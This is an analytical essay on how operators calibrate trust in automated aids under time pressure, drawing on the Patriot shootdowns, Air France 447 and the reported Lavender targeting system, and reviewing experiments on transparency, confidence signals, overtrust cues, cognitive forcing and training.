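On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request, got no reply and fired. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

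Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators have a much shorter time, about 15 seconds, to veto a launch in Patriot's automatic mode. The two figures may measure different things, because the British inquiry describes a crew that decided to launch, while the 15 seconds apply to a system that launches unless someone stops it.

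The crew had little information to check the classification against in the minute available. The army had programmed Patriot with broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent happened to match them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the electronic query, had failed without warning the pilots. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

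It is therefore doubtful that the crew would have judged better if they had felt calmer. More time could still have helped, even if they had not used it to think. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it.

The crew had also learned to trust Patriot before the emergency. According to the Ministry of Defence, the army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns at the request of an army general, traces this training to decisions made over two decades. He found that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles, but that the operators' training never covered this. The training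 consisted mostly of routine drills, and the army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. Cummings and colleagues quote the army describing its soldiers as "100% reliant" on Patriot. In Hoff and Bashir's model, this was learned trust, which the emergency exposed but did not necessarily distort.

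In the account given by Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, the second shootdown, on 2 April, resulted from an order that had an unintended effect, although it first looks like another case of deference. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing and people could take a second look. Radar interference then produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire, and the first available one did, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

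That officer evidently took the false track seriously, but he never accepted a recommendation to shoot. According to Hawley, he either did not know what his order would do or forgot it in the heat of the moment. Pressure may have caused the lapse, but the arrangement made it more likely by giving one command two meanings. The army had introduced that arrangement to prevent another accident. A board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Hawley is well informed but not neutral, since he had been warning the army about the automatic mode since 1992.

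Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that hostile radar was targeting him and fired on its source. A radar had locked on to him, but it belonged to a friendly Patriot battery, as Cummings and colleagues recount.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, points to a mismatch between Patriot's design and the conditions of the war, a cause that has little to do with anyone's state of mind. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but in the 30 days of fighting Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at the areas it protected, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would give nine correct warnings and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. During an attack by hundreds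 of missiles, almost all of the same system's warnings would be right. To calibrate their trust, the crews would have had to know how many friendly aircraft were in the sky, which a battery with poor communications could not easily find out.

Official explanations of the Tornado's loss differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed its procedures. The British inquiry listed many contributory factors, including the transponder, the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the aircraft's route, but not stress. Doctrine, training and missing information seem to explain this case best, and staying calm would not have given the crew that information.

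### When the automation handed over control

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to take over when the autopilot disconnected, whereas the crews on the *Vincennes* and in the Patriot batteries had to decide whether to believe a machine. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012.

Shortly after 2:10 Greenwich Mean Time on 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Without consistent readings, the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at 35,000 feet. The one at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned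 about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but none of the three recovered control. The aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The pilots had a correct warning and did not act on it, which alarm research defines as a failure to comply. But they had lost track of what the aircraft was doing, and the BEA concluded that they never recognised the stall, so they are very unlikely to have considered the warning and rejected it.

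The cockpit warnings and displays made this harder to work out. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again, so lowering the nose seemed to be a mistake and raising it seemed to help. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays also disappeared and came back several times, and they sometimes showed a nose-up command. Following that command would have made the stall worse.

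The BEA treated surprise as an important factor, and also found that the co-pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. These explanations are hard to separate because training makes a failure less surprising. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely, so the withdrawal of the automation was not enough to cause a crash. Stress, training and the interface are all good explanations in this case, and doctrine is a weaker one.

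The accident also shows how quickly trust may need to change. For less than a minute, the pilots were right to distrust their airspeed indicators. After that the readings were mostly usable again, but the crew no longer knew which instruments to believe.

### Twenty seconds for each target

In recent wars, armed forces have used AI to suggest whom or what to attack. The most detailed public account of how people handle such suggestions is an article by Yuval Abraham about a system called Lavender. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published it in April 2024, and it is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

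According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved its lists for broad use early in the war, although a sample check had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was a man, and described himself as little more than a stamp of approval.

The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. In February 2025, it told the Associated Press that analysts did use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, but that they and senior officers examined the targets independently.

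The officers and the military disagree about what Lavender is, but less about how people used it. The military described what its rules require and the officers described what they say they did, so both accounts of its use could be true if the officers did not follow the rules. The six officers may also have had an unusual experience, or their own reasons to speak. An inquiry could settle much of this by examining how long each review lasted, what the reviewer opened and how many suggestions he rejected.

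If the officer's account is accurate, his check could not have shown anyone how far to trust the system. Checking for a man's voice or name would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to a militant group. With an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 such mistakes, and a reviewer who approved nearly every name would never learn which ones were wrong. Lack of time was not the only obstacle, because ten minutes of the same check would have missed the same mistakes.

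The pressure also differed from that on the *Vincennes*. The officers described commanders who kept demanding more targets, not an immediate danger to themselves. One officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. By this reasoning, people under stress may rely on a machine because they distrust their own side's judgment, which is the comparison between trust and self-confidence that Lee and See describe. This does not establish that the machine deserves the reliance, because a system unaffected by grief can still make mistakes.

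### What pilots and the public report

Some automated systems leave people no time to make a decision. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system. If the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, it takes control and pulls up. This protects pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn.

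Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed and surveyed F-16 pilots about the system in the years after its introduction. Pilots said that they trusted it more after hearing of colleagues it had saved, and that unnecessary activations damaged their trust. They therefore formed their trust on the ground, from evidence about the system's performance, and the moment of danger had little chance to distort it. But rescue stories are selective evidence too, because a pilot hears about every aircraft the system saved and may hear much less about a brief, needless pull on the controls. As with the army aviators in the simulator, what pilots say about their trust may not match what they would do in a dive.

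*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first tried to identify an aircraft, then saw advice from either a human or an AI system and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to avoid its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have. Task difficulty, participants' confidence and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected their answers.

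The participants were members of the public who answered a survey in safety, so the experiment provides little evidence about fear. It also compares people with different levels of prior experience, who differ in education and occupation as well. Still, it suggests one reason why practice did not protect the Patriot crews. They had a lot of experience with Patriot's routines but little knowledge of its errors. Hawley argues that drills can make crews feel ready for combat while making them less able to adapt. If he is right, years of service are a poor measure of the kind of experience that reduces automation bias.

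### What investigators do not see

These cases show that trained people misjudge machines when lives are at stake, which experiments with stored images and simulated missiles cannot do. They do not show how often this happens, because investigators examine crashes but seldom examine cases where a hurried crew trusted a machine and was right.

Hawley calculates that two of the eleven American Patriot engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 sorties, that is one loss in about 20,500. Crews in the other nine engagements relied on the same system, probably with as little time, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably successful. No board asked whether those nine crews had deliberated or merely deferred to the system.

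Neither figure shows how well crews recognised Patriot's mistakes, because when a crew rejects a false track, there is no shootdown to investigate. The crews in the two shootdowns could have rejected 18 other false tracks, which would mean they caught 90% of the errors, or they could have rejected none. These possibilities would lead to opposite conclusions about the crews' trust.

Hindsight affects witnesses as well as investigators. Several members of the *Vincennes* crew recalled that the aircraft was at about 7,800 feet around the time they fired. Fogarty's team found that it passed through this altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. The witnesses had probably seen that reading but remembered it as coming earlier. Without the ship's recordings, investigators might have relied on these matching accounts and concluded that the crew had read its displays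 correctly. When there is no such recording, it is hard to know how much of an operator's account of her own trust took shape afterwards.

The cause an inquiry names also depends on what it was asked to explain. The navy's medical specialists had to say whether the situation had affected the crew's perception, and they pointed to stress. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, wanted to know how the army had got into a position where such shootdowns were almost inevitable, and Hawley pointed to design, training and culture. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and a slightly longer wait before firing probably would have too. Each of these problems was a cause in the sense that the accident would not have happened without it, but that does not tell us which one to fix to prevent the most accidents in future.

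## Trials of ways to keep trust accurate under pressure

Before an operator acts on her computer's warning, she has to notice how well the computer has been performing, evaluate the warning and decide how far to trust it. Pressure could interfere with each of these steps, and designers and trainers have proposed remedies for each. Most trials involved no pressure, or the same pressure for everyone, so they show at best that a remedy helps people in general. Researchers have to vary both the remedy and the pressure in the same experiment to find out whether the remedy protects people from the effects of pressure, and few have done so.

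### Showing how the machine reached its advice

A transparent machine displays the reasons for its advice along with the advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a model with three levels of transparency, in which the machine shows its proposed action, then the reasons for it, and then the predicted outcome and how uncertain that is. This should make advice easier to evaluate. An operator who can see that her computer marked an aircraft as hostile because of its course alone knows to check the radio signal.

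In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated aid's advice on uncrewed vehicles. When the aid was more transparent, participants used its advice more accurately and rated it as more trustworthy. But transparency did not reduce the loss of accuracy or the extra workload that came with the shorter limit. Tatasciore and Loft infer that time pressure affects how people process even highly transparent information.

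A detailed display may help people who are in a hurry even if it doesn't reduce the effect of haste. Suppose that haste lowers accuracy from 85% to 75% with a sparse display and from 91% to 81% with a detailed one. The loss is ten points with either display, but hurried people are still six points more accurate with the detailed one.

Experiments without time pressure have had mixed results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), transparency made people more accurate and faster, and lowered their workload. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* reports no gain in accuracy. Participants in that experiment could check the advice with a calculator for a small penalty. When more money was at stake, they checked more and rejected more wrong advice. With transparency, they checked less and no longer took extra time over high-stakes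 decisions. An overloaded operator could use the time saved, but by checking less she would also learn less about how often the machine is wrong.

More information may also help only under some conditions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although they had expected it to be most useful to people who received none. *Transparent Automated Advice* notes that transparency usually improves accuracy, but that some studies found no benefit and others found that it biased people towards agreeing with the machine.

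In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) advise designers to hide such information from busy pilots. They tested 24 US Army aviators on the army's version of the simulated cockpit. A computer model estimated workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above a limit, the system automated a task or suggested that the aviator do so. When it fell below a lower limit, the system handed a task back or suggested that the aviator take one back. In two of the four ten-minute sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the limits.

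The researchers conclude that the panel increased workload. The averages in their results table seem to point the other way.

| Measure (average of two sessions) | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at multitasking | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score on the monitoring task | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Workload questionnaire, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Understanding of the situation, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
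| Prediction of what comes next, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

In the workload analysis, only the first two measures differed significantly between the displays. The researchers had reversed these scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. Undoing that reversal shows that aviators did better on both when they could see the panel. Vogl and colleagues also write that hiding the panel improved prediction, but the average prediction score was more than twice as high with the panel shown. Only the scores for understanding were better with the panel hidden. Unless the table mislabels the sessions, the study is a weak reason to hide information from pilots. It also had no low-workload condition, so it could not have shown whether transparency helps less when people are busy.

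As a compromise, Vogl and colleagues suggest showing the details only when a pilot asks for them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) tested that option with 73 students who assigned vehicles to 150 missions. When students could choose the display, they picked the more detailed one for 41% of missions, and more often for missions they found difficult. But they used the advice no more accurately than with a fixed display. Choosing also takes some attention, and an operator who has overlooked a problem has no reason to ask for more detail about it.

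### Signals of the machine's own confidence

Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) point out in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* that a 99% success rate in tests doesn't show an operator whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the machine gets wrong. A confidence signal for each case could direct scarce attention to the cases that most need it. Suppose a machine issues 100 warnings, 20 of them wrong, and the operator has time to check 25. If she picks them at random, she will catch five errors on average. If the machine marks 25 warnings as doubtful and 15 of the errors are among them, she will catch 15 by checking those.

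Confidence signals have had uneven results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested telling people that the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this did not make their use of the aid more accurate. Cancro and colleagues warn that results are hard to compare because researchers use "confidence" to mean different things. In one study it meant the machine's past success in similar cases, and in another it meant how closely the current case resembled the machine's training examples.

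The quality of the signal probably matters more than its presence. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had people sort photographs of animals and vehicles with two versions of a classifier, both right 80% of the time. One version used the probability it assigned to its chosen label as its confidence, a common method that often gives high confidence to wrong answers. The other took its confidence from a second neural network trained to predict whether the classifier was right. Both versions displayed a request for help when their confidence was low, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to step in.

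In the first round, eight people worked with both versions. In each set of 50 photographs, the classifier made about ten errors. Participants failed to correct an average of 2.4 of these with the better signal and 4.8 with the ordinary one. They also took over unnecessarily 4.1 times instead of 9.4. The team's accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, and trust ratings rose by about a third. A second round with eight other people, in which the system also predicted the participant's trust, gave similar results.

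The higher trust ratings were probably deserved even though the classifiers were equally accurate, because a teammate that requests help at the right moments is more useful. However, the conditions were favourable. The participants were 16 engineers and scientists from the laboratory that built the system, the photographs were clear enough for anyone to label, and participants saw the classifier's answer and confidence after every trial. They had no other task, and everyone had the same five seconds.

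A confidence signal could also fail when operators most need it. If an enemy finds a way to make an airliner look like a bomber, the computer may be wrong but highly confident, and an operator who has learned to check only low-confidence warnings will accept this one unchecked. Warmsley and colleagues accept that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment in new situations.

### Warning people when they rely on the machine too much

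Constantly watching a confidence display adds to people's workload, which is one reason researchers have looked for ways to show a cue only when trust is inaccurate. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) built a system that infers overtrust from people's choices. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and, at each checkpoint, chose whether to inspect an image for potholes themselves or leave the inspection to the drone.

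The rule for detecting overtrust compares three quantities: the drone's accuracy, the person's own accuracy, and the person's trust in the drone relative to her confidence in herself. The system cannot observe the last of these, so it assumes that anyone who chooses the drone expects it to do better than she would. At each checkpoint it then works as follows:

1. If the person chose the drone although she would have been more accurate, the system records a possible case of overtrust.
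2. If it also recorded one at either of the previous two checkpoints, it concludes that she overtrusts the drone.
3. It then shows or plays a cue straight after her choice.

The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy dropped to 50%, while people who inspected the images themselves were still right well over 80% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed everyone that the drone's reliability had fallen. Four of the five groups each received a different additional cue, and the fifth received none.

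| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People who received no cue hardly changed their behaviour, even though the indicator was always in view. The written message, which said the choice might not be a good idea, had the largest effect. People who received it were also significantly better than those without a cue at telling roads with potholes from roads without them, although the overall percentage of correct results did not differ significantly between the groups.

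The method targets how people update their trust, which overload should impair according to theories of attention. But the experiment did not vary workload, and the pressure was mild. A participant could inspect 14 of the 22 required checkpoints by hand and still finish in time, by the researchers' estimates of how long each step took. The researchers also analysed only 116 of the 194 participants. The other 78 steered the drone off the route and ran out of time, and may have found the task most demanding.

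Time pressure would also undermine the detection rule. In the earlier example, the operator judges 90% of aircraft correctly when she has time and 65% in a hurry, and her computer is right 80% of the time. A system that used only the 90% figure would treat her as overtrusting whenever she followed the computer in a hurry, which is when she should follow it. Okamura and Yamada recognise that people may choose automation to save time or effort, and propose multiplying the person's accuracy by a factor that reflects such motives, but somebody would have to measure that factor under pressure. The rule also needs at least two questionable choices before it triggers a cue, so it can't help with a single missile warning.

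Cues also add something else to notice. Okamura and Yamada suspect that the noise of the drone and the storm masked the falling tone, and the red sign was easy to see but often had no effect. A busy operations room would make both problems worse.

A cue is itself advice from a machine and can be wrong. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, report preliminary results from an online search game in which players decided each round whether to accept a robot's findings without seeing them. When a robot that had performed well announced that it would do badly in the next round, the number of players accepting its findings fell from 23 to 13. When a robot that had performed badly apologised and promised to improve, the number rose from 10 to 18. Both messages moved trust in the intended direction, but away from what the robot's record supported. Players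 began to ignore the messages after about two rounds.

### Making people think first

Some remedies are meant to prevent uncritical acceptance by making people form their own judgment. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos call these "cognitive forcing" designs. They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design showed the AI's suggestion only on request, another asked for the person's own answer first, and a third delayed the suggestion by 30 seconds.

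These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit went mainly to people who said they enjoyed demanding thought. A thirty-second delay is tolerable when planning a meal, but it would use up most of the time the warship's operator has.

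Later work suggests that forced reflection can lower reliance without making it more selective. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-ray images with an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing its advice agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful, though they took no longer. Lower reliance would help an operator who defers too much, but harm the many people in the time-pressure experiments who already relied too little on good aids.

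Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments were more encouraging because time pressure did less harm when people looked for themselves before getting advice. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used logic puzzles to test different ways of offering AI help under time pressure. Time pressure changed how people used each kind of help and which kinds benefited them most. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the kinds of help differently from people who did not. A design that works well without time pressure may therefore be the wrong choice when people are hurried.

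Trials of feedback on trust have the same problem. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. This is good advice when there is time, but someone with 12 seconds can follow it only by neglecting something else, and someone whose working memory is already full may be unable to follow it at all.

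### Moving work to the machine

Adaptive automation addresses the overload itself by taking over some of a person's tasks when she is busy and returning them when she is not. Neerincx and colleagues cite a 2010 trial by Tjerk de Greef, Henryk Arciszewski and Mark Neerincx as evidence that this makes command-and-control work more efficient. They describe the setting as real-world, though the word in the trial's title is "realistic". Greater efficiency also doesn't mean better-calibrated trust, because an operator with more attention to spare will judge her computer better only if she uses some of that attention to check it.

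An older experiment instead gave people more work for a while. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) had people steer and manage fuel by hand while automation handled the engine task. Some people took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. Once it was automated again, they detected more of the automation's failures than people who had never taken over. This manual practice may counteract complacency, but it adds to the workload, so it should be scheduled for quiet periods of a watch.

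Adaptive systems also differ in whether the person or the system decides when to hand over a task. In two of the sessions in Vogl and colleagues' study, a coloured switch signalled a suggested change and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the other two, the system made the change itself. Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust. The clearest evidence is that aviators spent an average of 13% of their looking time on the fuel task while it was automated with voluntary handoffs, compared with 26% with forced ones. Ratings of the system's performance were slightly but not significantly higher with voluntary handoffs (4.2 compared with 4.0 out of 7).

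Looking less at automation that is right about 80% of the time could reflect either well-founded trust or complacency, and the study can't distinguish them because the automation's reliability never changed. Aviators may also have looked more after forced handoffs simply to find out which tasks were still theirs, which they already knew after voluntary handoffs because they had pressed the switch.

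A prompt timed to workload asks for a decision when the person is busiest. Even so, the aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study tended to accept prompts when they felt their workload was higher. A forced handoff spares the pilot that decision but may leave her unsure whether she or the automation is flying. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced handoffs for emergencies such as an imminent collision, when waiting for consent could do more harm than a moment of confusion.

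### Training before the emergency

People can learn about a machine's errors before they rely on it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced some of the aid's rare failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. This may explain why routine practice does not eliminate complacency, since trainees who only see a machine succeed learn not to check it.

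Training may also help people judge several machines separately. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which people supervised four drones that identified targets automatically. In one condition, the first drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right. People who knew how accurate each drone was checked the faulty one more than the rest, while people who did not know treated all four alike. But even the informed group checked the three perfect drones more than when all four were perfect. Combining this information with training on realistic scenarios gave the best results for how often and how quickly people checked. The experiments did not vary workload or time pressure, so it is unclear whether busy people would still check the faulty drone more than the others.

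Other programmes train people to cope with stress. In stress inoculation training, people learn how stress affects them, practise controlling it, and then apply those skills as the stress gradually increases. In 1996, Teri Saunders and colleagues pooled 37 studies and found that the training reduced anxiety and, to a lesser extent, improved performance under stress. In *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?* (2001), James Driskell, Joan Johnston and Eduardo Salas found that the benefits carried over to a new source of stress and to a new task, which matters because no exercise can reproduce every emergency.

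After the *Vincennes* disaster, the US Navy funded research on decisions under stress. In one resulting experiment, reported in *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained air-defence teams to recognise rising stress and respond by offering each other information without waiting for requests. The trained teams performed better than they had before training and better than untrained teams.

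These trials are among the few that deliberately exposed people to stress, but they measured anxiety, performance and communication, not trust in machines. A calmer crew that shares information faster might catch a computer's error sooner, but it might also act faster on a false warning if nobody has learned how the computer fails. Training would probably have to cover both stress and the machine's faults, but the trials described here tested the two kinds of training separately.

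### Doing the thinking beforehand

Remedies that require more thought at the moment of decision draw on attention that pressure has already made scarce. People might be able to do much of this thinking earlier, during training, when designing the system or when setting rules about when to defer to a machine.

Neerincx and colleagues' six guidelines for planning human-agent teamwork rely heavily on such preparation:

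- anticipate what is likely to happen, including peaks in workload
- reallocate tasks as urgency and workload change
- prepare routines, such as "plays" that a team can call by name, as in sport
- adapt how much information people receive, under rules agreed beforehand
- build explanations and critical questions about the machine's output into the work
- monitor performance, cooperation and the condition of team members

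The guidelines are informed opinion, drawn from the literature and two workshops, the second with 21 experts. The paper reports no trial of teams that followed them. The fifth guideline also illustrates the shared difficulty. Neerincx and colleagues think questions that make people reflect may be especially valuable under time pressure, but they also want to minimize the extra mental effort. A team could resolve this by asking most of the questions in briefings and debriefings, when it has time to answer them.

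A rule for when to defer can help more than advice to think harder. For example, an operator might be right 90% of the time when unhurried and 65% when hurried, with a computer that is always 80% accurate. If half of her decisions are hurried, she will be right 77.5% of the time by always judging for herself, 80% by always following the computer, and 85% by following it only when hurried. The last rule also means she won't have to assess the computer's trustworthiness during an attack.

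The rule works only if the figures behind it are accurate. If hurried decisions mostly happen during attacks, and jamming then cuts the computer's accuracy to 50%, the same rule will make her right only 70% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the computer. The Patriot crews also had a ready-made rule, which was to react quickly and trust the system. A rehearsed rule may be hard to drop, as Shiffrin and Schneider's participants found when the targets changed. Such a rule therefore needs a signal that it no longer applies, such as a jamming alarm, and crews have to practise dropping it as well as following it.

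Designers can also make an error easier to see. Admiral Crowe suggested a display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. On the *Vincennes*, this would have spared the crew from comparing successive altitudes during a gunfight. Unlike a prompt to reflect, such a display reduces the work of checking. But it helps only if someone looks at it, and only with errors that the designer foresaw.
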